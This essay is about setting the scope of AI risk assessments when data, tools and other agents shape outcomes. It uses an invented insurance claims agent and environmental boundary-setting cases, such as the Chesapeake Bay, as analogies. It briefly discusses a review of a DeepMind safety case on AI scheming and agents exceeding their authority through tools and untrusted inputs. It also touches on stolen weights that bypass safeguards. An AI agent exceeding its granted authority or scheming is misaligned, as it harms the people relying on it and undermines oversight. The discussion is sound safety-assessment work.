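# Setting the scope of an AI risk assessment when data, tools and other agents shape the outcome

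## What AI risk assessments cover and what they leave out

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how serious it would be. Companies carry out these assessments before they launch or buy a product, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require them for certain uses. The scope of an assessment is the set of things, the period and the kinds of harm that the assessor examines in detail. The boundary of that scope is hard to draw for AI because a product's behaviour depends largely on data, software and other companies' systems that the assessor may never see.

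### Models, deployed systems and agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines a model as a computer program, often learned automatically from data, that takes inputs and generates outputs. It defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, to make an application that people can use. Risk assessors need a broader concept, the deployed system, which consists of a model and the instructions, data, tools, people and controls involved in an organisation's use of it. A hospital and a games studio may license the same model but have deployed systems whose potential harms have very little in common.

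A tool is software that a model can call to look something up or get something done, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. If a chatbot misreads a hospital bill, it gives somebody a wrong answer, but an agent may pay the wrong amount before anyone has checked it. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agents as a rapidly growing source of risk.

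Upstream is everything that feeds into the system, including the data used to train the model and the documents and tool results it receives during use. Downstream is everything the system affects. An outside influence is anything beyond the boundary that changes the outcome, whether or not the assessor knows about it.

An audit checks a system, an organisation or its claims against stated criteria, and is ideally done by someone independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats audits as one kind of assessment. It uses "assessment" broadly to include evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation, and verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit does not correct a badly chosen scope. If the stated criteria concern only the model, even a careful and fully independent auditor will report only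 on the model.

### An invented claims agent

A hypothetical travel insurer uses an AI agent to settle 10,000 medical claims a month. The insurer has declared six connections for the agent: a commercial model, a store of policy documents, a document reader that another company runs, a price-lookup server, a payment service and email.

A typical claim begins when a traveller falls ill abroad and the hospital emails its bill. The document reader turns the attachment into text and figures. The agent fetches the traveller's policy from the document store, checks the charges against the price-lookup server and uses the commercial model to decide what the policy covers. It then instructs the payment service and emails the result. Some hospitals use their own agents to write the bills. The insurer's six declared connections include email, but not the hospital agents that the system reaches through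 it.

Real insurers already argue about something similar. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reported that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents US health insurers, put the cost of AI-backed billing tools at about $942 million over two years. The association said spending had risen without the increase in treatment it would expect if patients were sicker. Vendors answer that the software corrects years of under-documentation by hospitals and doctors. Even if the vendors are right and the higher bills are more accurate, insurers' costs rose because of software they neither chose nor run.

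An assessor who tested only the commercial model in the invented system would examine one of its six connections and none of the hospitals' agents. Published evidence suggests that assessments are often about this narrow.

### Measurement clusters on the model

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures, proposed in 257 peer-reviewed computing papers, for assessing whether AI systems live up to ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Of these, 453 (57.3%) examine the model, 337 (42.6%) the output, 201 (25.4%) how users interact with the output, and 128 (16.2%) the data. The shares add up to more than 100% because one measure can cover several parts of the system.

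*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026), which draws on the same count, reports that 3% of the 791 measures, or about two dozen, assess the full AI system. Fifteen of these concern sustainability, for example total energy consumption, so fewer than ten examine a complete system for any other kind of harm.

The papers behind the count date from 2011 to 2023, before agents were in wide use (Rismani, Davis and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*). The count covers measures that researchers proposed, which may differ from what companies do when they assess a product. It still shows which ready-made methods are available to an assessor.

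Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. A good model score may well be evidence that a product is safe, but this literature gives no way to judge how strong that evidence is.

There are still good reasons to test models. Brundage and colleagues argue for concentrating audits on the developers of the most capable models because a safety improvement in a widely used model reaches every product that companies build on it. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. The insurer does need to know about its commercial model, but treating that knowledge as sufficient would be a mistake. Brundage and colleagues call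 this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from examining a part, or a simplified version, as if it were the whole.

Several recent works describe that error in practice. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) presents evidence that a model's output changes with the interface people use and with whether the model can search. Tests often go through the developer interface, which programmers use, and so can miss how the product behaves for its actual users. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe evaluation as still mainly done offline, before deployment, although many of the most consequential behaviours appear only afterwards. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, argues that a model which behaves acceptably alone can exceed its authority once someone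 attaches tools, permissions and untrusted inputs. This claim is not a measured result, but it fits the invented insurer closely, since every hospital bill is an untrusted input to a system with permission to pay.

Sometimes a reader cannot tell what the assessor examined. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case concerned an "AI model", but the reviewers could not establish whether that meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. They recommended that developers give reviewers an explicit description of the system under discussion. Davis and colleagues cite a published audit of skin-cancer classification "systems" that measured only properties of the model, such as sensitivity,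 the share of true cases it detects. Even if nobody intends to mislead, readers who aren't told the boundary of an assessment will assume one, and it will often be wider than the assessor had in mind.

### Audits that look at the joins

Some auditors examine how the parts of a system work together. Aerospace has had dedicated audits of this kind since the 1960s. Davis and colleagues studied how far AI has adopted similar audits. They begin with the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Two failures of integration, neither confined to a single component, contributed to the crashes. Boeing updated and deployed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering the errors that resulted.

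They did a scoping review, a systematic survey that maps what a literature contains. They searched six databases for documents in which a term for AI appeared near a term for auditing, and added 77 items from their own collection, which gave them 4,259 documents to screen. They kept the 58 that audited an AI system and looked at interactions beyond the model. The 4,259 included 1,443 duplicates, as well as papers in which AI was only the tool for auditing something else, so 58 out of 4,259, or about 1%, is not the share of AI audits that look at integration.

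About two thirds (65.5%) of the 58 documents propose or conceptualise a method rather than apply an existing one. Together they put forward more than 28 different approaches, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Nearly 75% take an internal approach, in which the organisation in effect checks itself, largely because outsiders cannot access the data and the model. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal audit. Few of the documents assess qualities specific to integration. Only about a tenth assess compatibility, meaning whether the connections between parts work in alignment, and fewer assess whether anyone holds clear authority over the decisions that pass across those connections.

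The most useful result for somebody setting a scope is a map of three places where parts meet.

| Where parts meet | Hospital example from Davis and colleagues | The invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | Sending patient records to a diagnostic model may introduce formatting errors that alter its output | The document reader may misplace a decimal point in the figures that the agent uses |
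| Between a system and its environment | Physicians work the AI's recommendations into their triage of patients | Hospitals learn which wording gets a bill through and adjust their bills |
| Between AI systems | A commercial language model summarises patient records for another model that predicts clinical risk | A hospital's agent writes the bill that the insurer's agent reads |

Effects between a system's components mostly run in one direction, from data to model to output, so an auditor with access can often trace a fault to its source. Developers do much of this work because they have the access. People also react to the system, and their reactions become its next inputs, so effects between the system and its environment run in loops. To assess these loops, auditors rely on scenario tests, user surveys and the judgement of people who know the setting, and they have fewer agreed thresholds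 for failure.

The 58 documents gave the least coverage to the connections between AI systems. Fewer than 30% dealt with general-purpose or generative AI. Those that did tended to assess the upstream model and the downstream product separately, and the companies behind them rarely worked together on a complete trace. Failures at this connection are easy to find. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial start-up that lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning, a risk that no test of Claude's abilities would have revealed. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and Belo's only recourse was an online form.

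The documents on joins between systems concern a supplier's model inside a customer's product, where a contract connects the two parties. No such contract governs how a hospital's billing agent and an insurer's claims agent should behave when they interact. Their interaction belongs by definition in the last row of the table, but the literature that Davis and colleagues found contains little about it.

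The review's searches ended in November 2024, so it misses two years in which agents spread quickly. *R-BED*, from November 2026, shows that work on whole systems has continued. Still, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published that February, described systematic evaluations of agents' reliability as limited and lacking standardisation. It also noted that evidence on how agents behave towards one another was still scarce.

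### How effects build up along a chain

Parts that each work acceptably can produce a bad result together, and a map of the connections between them does not explain how. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) propose the idea of a cascade, in which each component changes what the next one receives and the changes accumulate. Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that a company provides to support its employees' mental health.

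An employee types that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database attaches the employee's recent messages, which mention project deadlines and late-night work. An outside service analyses the message with this context and classifies it as a mental-health crisis. That classification triggers a crisis intervention plan, which goes to the company's server and then, with the context, to a language model. The model writes a therapeutic response suited to a crisis. The employee's remark about momentary stress is now a high-priority case with a formal report on file.

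A tester who examined only the language model would pass it, because it received a crisis plan and wrote an appropriate reply. The classifier might also pass, since a run of late-night messages about deadlines is some evidence of distress, and so might the database, which only retrieved true records. A tester of the whole chatbot would notice the unwarranted report. But as Neumann and Singh point out, tests of a finished application can reveal a failure without showing which combination of parts caused it, and therefore who should fix it.

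They name three obstacles for an auditor of such a chain. One is that the parts blend. Borrowing a metaphor from earlier work, they compare an AI supply chain to a soup. Unlike a salad, a soup can't be separated into its ingredients, so nobody can reliably tell which one caused an off taste, and the fault may lie in the combination. At the invented insurer, an overpayment might happen only when a slightly misread bill coincides with an ambiguous policy clause, each harmless without the other. Testing the document reader and the policy store separately would not reveal the problem.

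Another obstacle is that each company in the chain generally sees and controls only its own part. Companies may also divide the same system into different parts. The insurer lists the document reader as a single item, while its supplier may see a model, several filters and a queue for human review. Publishing a model's inner workings helps only partly, because the software around the model can stay hidden. Vadlamani and colleagues reach a similar view of auditing, where no one sees everything. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders and users often see real behaviour that controlled tests miss.

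The remaining obstacle is that systems choose some of their components while they run. In the chatbot, the classifier's answer determines which components handle the message next. An agent may decide which tools to call for each task, and could even find and use a service that nobody listed in advance. If the insurer's agent consults the price-lookup server only when a charge looks unusual, a test on ordinary claims will never use that connection. An inventory of components, which software engineers call a bill of materials, records what the agent could use but not what it used on a given claim.

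Neumann and Singh's case is conceptual. They measured no cascades, and the chatbot is a thought experiment, so their work supports the claim that such failures can happen but gives no estimate of how often. They accept that some components stay separable and that auditors can check those individually. For most of its six connections, the insurer could find out by experiment whether the component is separable. This is harder for the hospitals' agents because the insurer cannot inspect them or keep them unchanged during a test, and it may be unable to tell from a bill whether one of them wrote it.

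## How ecologists and water managers treat influences from outside

The invented insurer still has to decide how its assessment will treat hospital agents it cannot inspect. Ecologists and water managers face the same kind of decision. Polluted air, seawater, animals and fertiliser from distant farms enter the areas they study, often from places where they have no authority. Their methods for handling these influences, and some of their mistakes, date back several decades.

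### Choosing a measurable edge

An ecologist who studies a forest has to decide where the ecosystem ends, because the forest exchanges water, gases and animals with the land around it. In the 1960s, the ecologists Herbert Bormann and Gene Likens chose their boundary so that they could measure most of what crossed it. They studied small watersheds, each an area of land that drains into a single stream, at Hubbard Brook, a US Forest Service experimental forest in the mountains of New Hampshire.

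Timothy Fahey, who edited the introduction to the study's online synthesis, explains why this works. Rain and snow that fall on a small watershed can leave only down the stream or back into the air, by evaporation and through plants, if the bedrock lets no water through. The stream at the foot of each watershed runs through a V-shaped notch in a small dam, where instruments record the flow continuously. Researchers take weekly water samples there and multiply the concentration of each element by the flow to calculate how much of it has left. Collectors around the forest measure what arrives. About 1,400 mm of rain and snow falls in a year and roughly 900 mm leaves by the stream, so researchers can work out that about 500 mm must have returned to the air without measuring it directly.

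The same bookkeeping works for chemical elements that have no gaseous form, such as calcium:

weathering = stream output − atmospheric input + change in storage

Weathering is the release of an element from minerals in the soil, and storage is the amount held in the trees and the soil's organic matter. Suppose the stream carries away 10 units of calcium each year, rain and dust bring in 2, and the growing trees take up 3. The minerals must then have released 11 units.

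Nitrogen does have gaseous forms, and its budget at Hubbard Brook does not balance. In *Nitrogen*, another chapter of the synthesis, Groffman puts the current input from the atmosphere at about 6 kg per hectare a year, down from a peak of 9.5 kg. Over the past 20 years the stream has carried away less than 1.5 kg a year on average, so at least 4.5 kg a year is staying in the watershed or leaving by a route that nobody has measured properly. The trees are not storing it, because the amount of nitrogen they hold levelled off in the 1990s and has since fallen slightly.

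The missing nitrogen may be escaping as gas, which is hard to detect because air is already mostly nitrogen. It may also be building up in the mineral soil, which holds nearly three quarters of the watershed's nitrogen and varies so much from spot to spot that researchers have not been able to measure changes in it. In the 1960s and 1970s the discrepancy was the opposite. The young forest added about 17 kg of nitrogen a year to its wood, roots and leaves while the stream removed another 4.5 kg, far more than any known input could supply. Even unexplained, an imbalance like this shows that the list of inputs, outputs and stores is incomplete or wrong somewhere, though it does not show where.

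Once the researchers had budgets for the intact forest, they could experiment on a whole watershed. Fahey recounts in a chapter on the forest's chemistry that they removed the trees from one watershed to see how the flows would respond. Groffman reports that nitrate in its stream rose above 50 mg per litre. Living roots no longer took up the nitrogen that decomposition released, so soil bacteria converted it to nitrate and water washed it out.

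The edge that Bormann and Likens chose works much better for water than for air. According to the Hubbard Brook Ecosystem Study, the forest lies downwind of many pollution sources in the eastern and midwestern United States and has received excess nitrogen, sulphur and metals for decades. Groffman estimates that the natural input of atmospheric nitrogen was probably below 1 kg per hectare a year, so most of today's 6 kg comes from human activity elsewhere. The researchers can include this nitrogen in their budget by measuring it where it arrives, without modelling every power station upwind. They are treating it as a boundary condition, which is an outside influence that an analyst measures or assumes at the edge without modelling its origin.

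### Food webs that depend on the outside

Some systems receive more from outside than they produce. In *Toward an Integration of Landscape and Food Web Ecology*, Polis, Anderson and Holt (1997) gathered evidence that ecologists had underestimated how common this is. They used the term "spatial subsidy" for a resource from one habitat, such as nutrients, dead plant matter or prey, that raises the productivity of a population in another. The supply is "donor-controlled", meaning the animals or plants that benefit from it do not affect how fast it renews.

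Their main case is a group of desert islands in the Gulf of California. Plants grow poorly there, yet the smaller islands support dense populations of spiders, scorpions and lizards because food comes from the sea. Each metre of shoreline receives about 28 kg of seaweed and carcasses a year, which feed scavengers and, through them, predators. Seabirds also bring nutrients ashore in their droppings. Given enough rain, plants produce 13.6 times as much on islands with seabirds as on islands without them. Spiders are about four times as abundant on the seabird islands, and lizards nearly five times.

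Polis and colleagues predicted that 42 of 68 islands in the Gulf receive more biomass from the sea than their own plants produce. Chemical analysis confirmed that spiders on the coast had a more marine diet than spiders inland. An ecologist who studied only the land could count every animal on such an island correctly and still be unable to explain the numbers.

Small islands depend on the sea more than large ones do because they have more shoreline for their area. Polis and colleagues suggest that a habitat receives more input when its edge is longer, when things cross that edge more easily, and when the source is closer. By that reasoning, the invented insurer's agent resembles a small island, because it has little content of its own and gets almost everything it uses to settle a claim through its connections.

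An outside input can also do harm away from where it enters. On the Baja California coast, coyotes get about half their food from the sea, and rodents are scarcer there than on islands without coyotes. Food from the sea keeps coyotes numerous even as rodents decline, whereas a predator that relied on rodents alone would decline with them.

A simple model in the same paper shows how far this can go when the predators themselves arrive from elsewhere. Suppose that they enter a habitat at a steady rate *I* and that each one leaves or dies at a rate *e*. Their number then settles at *I/e* even if they find nothing to eat. If each predator kills local prey at a rate *a*, and the prey population can grow at a rate of *r* at most, the prey die out when

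*I/e* > *r/a*

Conditions elsewhere determine *I*. A researcher who studied only the local prey could measure their growth rate perfectly and fail to predict their extinction.

### The Chesapeake Bay boundary from 1987 to 2003

For water managers, the choice of boundary also affects who has to cut pollution. The Chesapeake Bay, on the Atlantic coast of the United States, has a watershed of 166,000 km² that includes parts of six states and the District of Columbia. Nitrogen and phosphorus from sewage, farms and other sources feed algae in the Bay. When the algae die, their decomposition uses up oxygen that fish and shellfish need.

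*Development of the Chesapeake Bay Watershed Total Maximum Daily Load Allocation* (Linker, Batiuk and colleagues, 2013) describes how the boundary changed as governments tried to reduce these nutrients. A 1987 agreement called for cutting the overall nutrient loads entering the main part of the Bay by at least 40%. In 1992 officials turned that goal into amounts for each river basin, but they applied the 40% only to "controllable" loads. Their definition effectively left out nitrogen that falls from the air and all runoff from forest, which covers more than 60% of the watershed. It also left out every load from Delaware, New York and West Virginia, because those states had not signed the agreement.

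| Year | Loads to which the cut applied | Nitrogen cut, against 1985 | Phosphorus cut, against 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Overall nutrient loads | At least 40% | At least 40% |
| 1992 | "Controllable" loads from three states and the District of Columbia | 22% | 33% |
| 2003 | Loads from all six states and the District of Columbia | 48% | 53% |

The estimated nitrogen load in 1985 was 155 million kg. A 40% cut would have removed 62 million kg a year, and a 22% cut about 34 million. The narrower definition therefore left about 28 million kg a year in place while the official target stayed at 40%.

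The definition excluded a larger share of the nitrogen than of the phosphorus. If a 40% cut in controllable nitrogen amounted to 22% of all nitrogen, only about 55% of the nitrogen counted as controllable. The same calculation gives about 83% for phosphorus. A likely reason is that much more of the Bay's nitrogen travels by air, so a boundary that ignored the air worked tolerably for phosphorus but badly for nitrogen.

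The officials of 1992 could hardly have assigned cuts to New York, which had not signed the agreement. But they could have kept New York's nitrogen in the total and reported that the cuts they were able to assign fell well short of 40%. By using the word "controllable", they combined two separate decisions, who must act and what to count.

Officials revised the boundary in stages. In 1997 they gave three southern rivers, the Rappahannock, York and James, limits of their own. These rivers enter the Bay near the ocean and their water leaves it relatively quickly, so they contribute less to the loss of oxygen in the main Bay. Officials based the new limits on what each river's tidal waters needed, including underwater grasses and enough oxygen for the animals living there. In 2000 the governments agreed to account better for air pollution and to work more closely with the three upstream states.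 The 2003 allocation included all six states and the District of Columbia, and was the first to limit sediment as well.

The wider boundary gave the governments a more accurate account of how much pollution they had to cut, but they still had to make the cuts. By 2007 it was clear that the planned reductions would fall short. In 2010 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a total maximum daily load, a legal limit on the pollution that the Bay may receive, with a 2025 deadline for putting the necessary measures in place.

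### The airshed and the ocean

An airshed is the area whose emissions supply most of the pollution that falls on a given place. Managers needed to define one for Chesapeake Bay because much of its nitrogen comes from the air. EPA's *Air Pollution in the Chesapeake Bay Watershed*, a web page last updated in 2025, attributes about a third of the Bay's nitrogen to air pollution. Between 6% and 8% of the total falls directly on tidal water, and another 25% to 28% falls on land and then washes into the Bay. Only part of the nitrogen that falls on land reaches the Bay, so managers also have to estimate a delivery factor, the share of an upstream load that reaches the place where it does harm.

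*Computing Atmospheric Nutrient Loads to the Chesapeake Bay Watershed and Tidal Waters* (Linker, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) reports that about 51% of the nitrogen deposited from the air comes from beyond the watershed. The airshed for nitrogen oxides, which come mainly from engines, power stations and industrial boilers, is the area that supplies an estimated 75% of their deposition. It covers 1.48 million km², roughly nine times the area of the watershed. Ammonia, which comes mostly from manure and fertiliser, does not travel as far, so its airshed is slightly smaller.

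The 75% is a chosen cut-off, and the calculation still includes the other 25%. The air model covered the whole continental United States and parts of Canada and Mexico, with 12 km grid cells around the Bay and coarser 36 km cells elsewhere. At the model's outer edges, the researchers used pollutant concentrations from a global model.

The researchers also treated the Atlantic as a boundary condition. Seawater entering at the mouth of the Bay supplies about a quarter of the Bay's total nitrogen, and most of that is beyond anyone's control. They set a nitrogen concentration at the mouth rather than modeling the ocean's nitrogen cycle, and adjusted that concentration when a proposed policy would change it.

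Earlier research had estimated that the coastal ocean of the north-eastern United States receives 2.02 billion kg of nitrogen a year: 1.54 billion from deep water, 0.27 billion from rivers and 0.21 billion from the air. Under the strictest air-pollution controls that the researchers considered, the amount from the air would drop by about a third, to 0.14 billion kg. This would lower the total by about 3%, to 1.95 billion kg, and they reduced the ocean concentration in the Bay model accordingly. They needed this calculation to know that holding the ocean concentration fixed would have introduced only a small error.

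No government received a target for the ocean, but nitrogen falling from the air onto tidal water got its own limit of 7.1 million kg a year. This was the first total maximum daily load to include an explicit limit on nitrogen from the air. EPA took responsibility for meeting it through national emission rules. Officials had classed this nitrogen as uncontrollable in 1992, but the federal government could control part of it by regulating power stations further west, which the Bay states could do little about. Linker and colleagues projected that nitrogen deposited from power-station emissions would fall from 100 million kg in 1990 to 25 million in 2020.

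### Three rules for drawing a boundary

The Bay's managers did not set out general rules, but their experience supports three that an AI assessor can use.

*Each pollutant needs its own boundary.* The watershed was nearly adequate for phosphorus, but nitrogen needed an airshed nine times as large. In an AI assessment, the kinds of harm take the place of pollutants. At the invented insurer, an overpayment may begin with a hospital's billing agent, so the boundary for overpayments has to include at least the bills those agents write. A leak of medical records is more likely to involve the document reader's supplier or the email service, and may have nothing to do with the hospitals' billing software. A single boundary for both harms would probably be too narrow for one and waste effort on the other.

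*The boundary should follow from the water that needs protection.* In 1992 officials started from a list of signatories, so the boundary followed state borders, which nitrogen crosses. The later standards started from the needs of animals in the Bay. Linker and colleagues explain that bottom-dwelling worms and clams in the deepest channels need at least 1 mg of oxygen per litre of water at all times, while sturgeon in open water need 3.2 mg. Managers could work back from such figures to the nutrients responsible for low oxygen, wherever they came from. The insurer's list of six declared connections is like the list of signatories. An assessor who starts from it will test only those six connections, but one who starts from a wrongly paid claim and asks what could have caused it will soon come to the hospitals' agents, which are not on the list.

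*Assessors should count even what they cannot control.* The researchers' models of the Bay included nitrogen from the ocean and organic nitrogen and phosphorus from the air, even though no local measure would reduce them. The Bay responds to the whole load, so leaving part of it out makes cuts to the rest look more effective than they are. Suppose the invented insurer promises to reduce overpayments by 40% but counts only those that arise within its own six connections. If those make up 55% of the total, it will reduce the total by only 22%, the same shortfall as in the Chesapeake. Counting the rest might lead the insurer to check bills more strictly or set a target it can meet, though it would not gain power over the hospitals.

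### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Rivers and forests give no direct evidence about AI systems, and the comparison fails in several ways that affect how an assessor can use it.

A watershed and the air above it change slowly. Rivers keep roughly the same courses for generations, and the nitrate that rain carried onto the Chesapeake watershed fell by about 30% between 1985 and 2005. Because the change was gradual, the researchers could model dry deposition in detail for one year, 2002, and adjust it for the long-term trend to represent every year from 1985 to 2005. An AI supplier, by contrast, can replace or withdraw a model overnight, as happened to the start-up Belo. A value that an assessor measures at the edge of an AI system therefore needs a date, because it may be obsolete within weeks.

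Another difference is that matter is conserved and errors are not. Every kilogram of nitrogen that enters a watershed must either leave or stay there, so the gap in the Hubbard Brook budget shows that something was missed or mismeasured. A wrong price in the insurer's lookup server can distort a thousand claims and remain there to distort the next, while a clerk who notices a misread bill can remove that error completely. An assessor therefore cannot add up the errors that enter and subtract those that leave.

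Some things that pass through an AI system do balance, however. Every claim that the invented insurer receives should end up paid, refused or still open, and money leaving through the payment service should match the approved claims. A discrepancy would reveal a lost claim, a duplicate payment or a payment with no claim behind it. The check would miss a claim that the agent paid once and on time but in the wrong amount. It would also be unwise to expect complete accounts from a system that changes every few weeks, given that researchers with more than 60 years of measurements have not closed the nitrogen budget of a small forest.

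To test whether their limits would protect the Bay, the managers used the weather of 1993 to 1995, a wet period with river flows that occur about once in ten years. This is reasonable because nobody directs storms at the gaps in a plan. Past frequency is a poor guide when someone can direct the influence, as a fraudster can. If the insurer's agent misreads one unusual bill format, that format might be rare in last year's claims and common in next year's because fraudsters have started using it.

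A related problem can arise even when hospitals are honest. Polis and colleagues could often treat the supply from outside as independent of the animals that consumed it, although they expected some feedback where animals move between habitats. The insurer's commercial model is also fairly independent of the insurer, since one customer has little effect on it. The hospitals' agents are not, because their bills may change the month after the insurer starts refusing a certain charge. A fixed value for "typical hospital bills" would therefore be wrong as soon as the insurer acted on it. A boundary condition is safest for an influence that does not respond to the system under assessment.

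These differences weaken the calculations more than they weaken the three rules. Adding loads together depends on the loads being conserved, and using long-term averages depends on conditions changing slowly. The rules concern what to include, and the reasons for them apply to any system that outside influences can harm. If anything, fast change and adversaries strengthen the case for counting influences the assessor does not control.

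### Auditing algorithms as parts of ecosystems

Rakova and Dobbe (2023), in *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, had already proposed using environmental thought to widen AI audits. They drew on environmental justice, a movement and research field concerned with who bears environmental harm and who has a say in the decisions behind it. They hold that algorithmic systems are literally part of the social, natural and technical systems around them, and that auditors who separate the two will miss harms that arise from the relations between them.

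Their method examines the links, or "couplings", between people and nature, between nature and technology, and between people and technology. They combine these with three themes from environmental justice to produce a grid of questions for auditors. The questions include how the material effects of computing infrastructure vary between communities, whose knowledge counts in building and auditing a system, and whether the system's use of resources burdens vulnerable groups. They also recommend that audits include more perspectives and report a wider range of conclusions, that people have meaningful access to redress, and that auditors evaluate effects in the particular places where they occur.

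For scoping, the most useful part of Rakova and Dobbe's approach is its attention to power. They want auditors to ask which actors determine a system's boundary, and the Chesapeake history shows why. In 1992, states' loads were counted according to who had signed the agreement rather than how nitrogen moved. At the invented insurer, the company would normally set the scope, and a traveller whose claim the agent had wrongly refused would have no part in it. The company might then examine its own losses from overpayments and neglect travellers' losses from wrongful refusals. An assessment that used the grid would also cover energy and water use, which an assessment of payment errors would leave out.

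The grid is much less help in deciding where to stop. Almost any AI system has some connection to mining, electricity, public institutions and social habits, and the grid sets no threshold below which a link is too weak to pursue. The Bay researchers had a threshold, though an arbitrary one, in their 75% airshed, and they had estimates of the size of each load. An insurer could answer every question in the grid without learning whether misread bills cause more wrong payments than ambiguous policies do. The grid also has no question about how one AI system affects another, although it would have been hard in a 2023 paper to anticipate billing agents and claims agents dealing with each other.

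Rakova and Dobbe offer the questions as a starting point and might not see the lack of numbers as a fault. They cite with approval a call to move away from narrow risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis towards methods that involve the public. But one of their examples, a British exercise on radioactive waste disposal, combined public deliberation with quantitative decision analysis. The Bay programme likewise needed both a political agreement to include the upstream states and a model of what those states contributed. An assessor could use the grid early to find people and harms that the company has overlooked, and would then need measurements to decide which influences on those harms to examine in detail.

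## Choosing the outcomes to protect and drawing the boundary around them

Assessors cannot judge whether an influence matters until they know what harm it might contribute to. Environmental assessors therefore start by naming the things that must not be harmed, which they call valued components, such as a fish population or a town's drinking water. The equivalent in an AI assessment is a protected outcome, such as the correct payment of a claim.

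### How environmental assessors set a scope

Valued components became important because assessors used to review projects one at a time, which could miss their combined effects. A dam, a mine and a road may each do tolerable damage to a river but together could destroy it. *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management*, an overview by the International Association for Impact Assessment, traces attempts to deal with this problem to the early 1970s. In 1979, US regulations defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to other past, present and "reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever carries them out. Official guidance on assessing these impacts came only in the late 1990s, after a series of court challenges in which the lack of an established method was often a central issue.

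In Canada, a company that proposes a major project has to assess the project's effects in combination with those of other activities. According to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Policy Framework for Assessing Cumulative Effects under the Impact Assessment Act* (2023), the company first predicts the project's residual effects, which are those that remain after measures to reduce them. The cumulative assessment should include any component with a harmful residual effect, however small. It should also include any component whose safety relies heavily on an uncertain protective measure, and any that worries the public or Indigenous communities.

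The company then sets separate limits in space and time for each component. The area must be large enough to contain the effects of both the project and other activities on that component. A caribou herd and the air in a nearby village would probably need different study areas, even if the same mine threatened both.

The *Good Practice Handbook on Cumulative Impact Assessment and Management* (2013), from IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, offers companies in emerging markets six steps in a similar order. Companies choose the components and set their boundaries in the first step, then list other activities and natural pressures in the second. In IAIA's six steps, assessors instead set the boundaries while they list the other activities. In both processes, assessors choose what to protect before looking for everything that might harm it.

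### Which future changes to include

Canada's tests for future activities depend mainly on how far another developer's plans have advanced. An activity is "certain" if it will or very probably will go ahead, for example because its developer has the necessary permits or is obtaining them. It is "reasonably foreseeable" if it is expected to go ahead, for example because the developer has publicly announced that it will seek permits. Under the 2023 framework, a company must include "certain" activities and should generally include "reasonably foreseeable" ones.

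The agency is rewriting its guidance. The 2023 framework is still online, with a notice that it may not reflect current practice. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada published an interim document, *Generic requirements for Impact Statements* (2025), in August 2025 and another interim version, *Generic requirements for Tailored Information and Studies Guidelines* (2026), in July 2026. The 2026 rules on cumulative effects refer only to "reasonably foreseeable" future activities and have no separate category for activities that are certain to happen. This makes the rule stricter, because companies must now include the reasonably foreseeable activities unless the guidelines for their own project say otherwise. They must also give a reason for each boundary and for each component they exclude from the cumulative assessment. The Canadian government has proposed changes to the underlying law,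 so the rules may change again.

Two other requirements in the 2026 version would be useful in AI assessments. Companies must describe how conditions would probably change if they never built the project. For the invented insurer, this would mean estimating how many claims its human staff would have paid wrongly, and how hospital bills would have changed anyway. Companies must also describe possible accidents and malfunctions, including unlikely ones, and consider sabotage and other malicious acts. An assessor who looked only at likely events would miss most fraud against the insurer.

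The foreseeability tests need adapting. Mines require permits, which create a public record, often years in advance, but a hospital can start using a billing agent without telling anybody, and a fraudster won't announce a new scheme. Some changes to AI systems do leave a record. Once a supplier has published a withdrawal date for a model, the withdrawal is certain in the Canadian sense, and a feature that the supplier has announced but not yet scheduled is reasonably foreseeable.

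When nobody has announced a change, an assessor could ask whether similar organisations are already making it and whether others would gain by following. The spread of hospital billing agents meets both criteria, since US insurers are already complaining about what AI billing tools cost them. This standard is looser than Canada's, and a determined assessor could use it to justify including almost anything. Writing down the evidence for each expected change would help limit the list.

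### What to assess: model, system, company or ecosystem

AI assessors also disagree about whether the unit of assessment should be a model, a deployed system, a whole company or the wider ecosystem of companies and people that affect one another.

The best argument for assessing models is that some dangerous abilities stay with a model wherever it is used. If a model can give someone workable help with a biological weapon, it has that ability whether a company builds it into a homework app or a claims agent. Only the safeguards differ, and a model can lose them. Brundage and colleagues point out that a thief who steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can use them without the developer's safeguards. Anyone can do much the same with a model whose developer has published the weights. Customers are also badly placed to look for such abilities, since few employ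 experts in fields such as virology.

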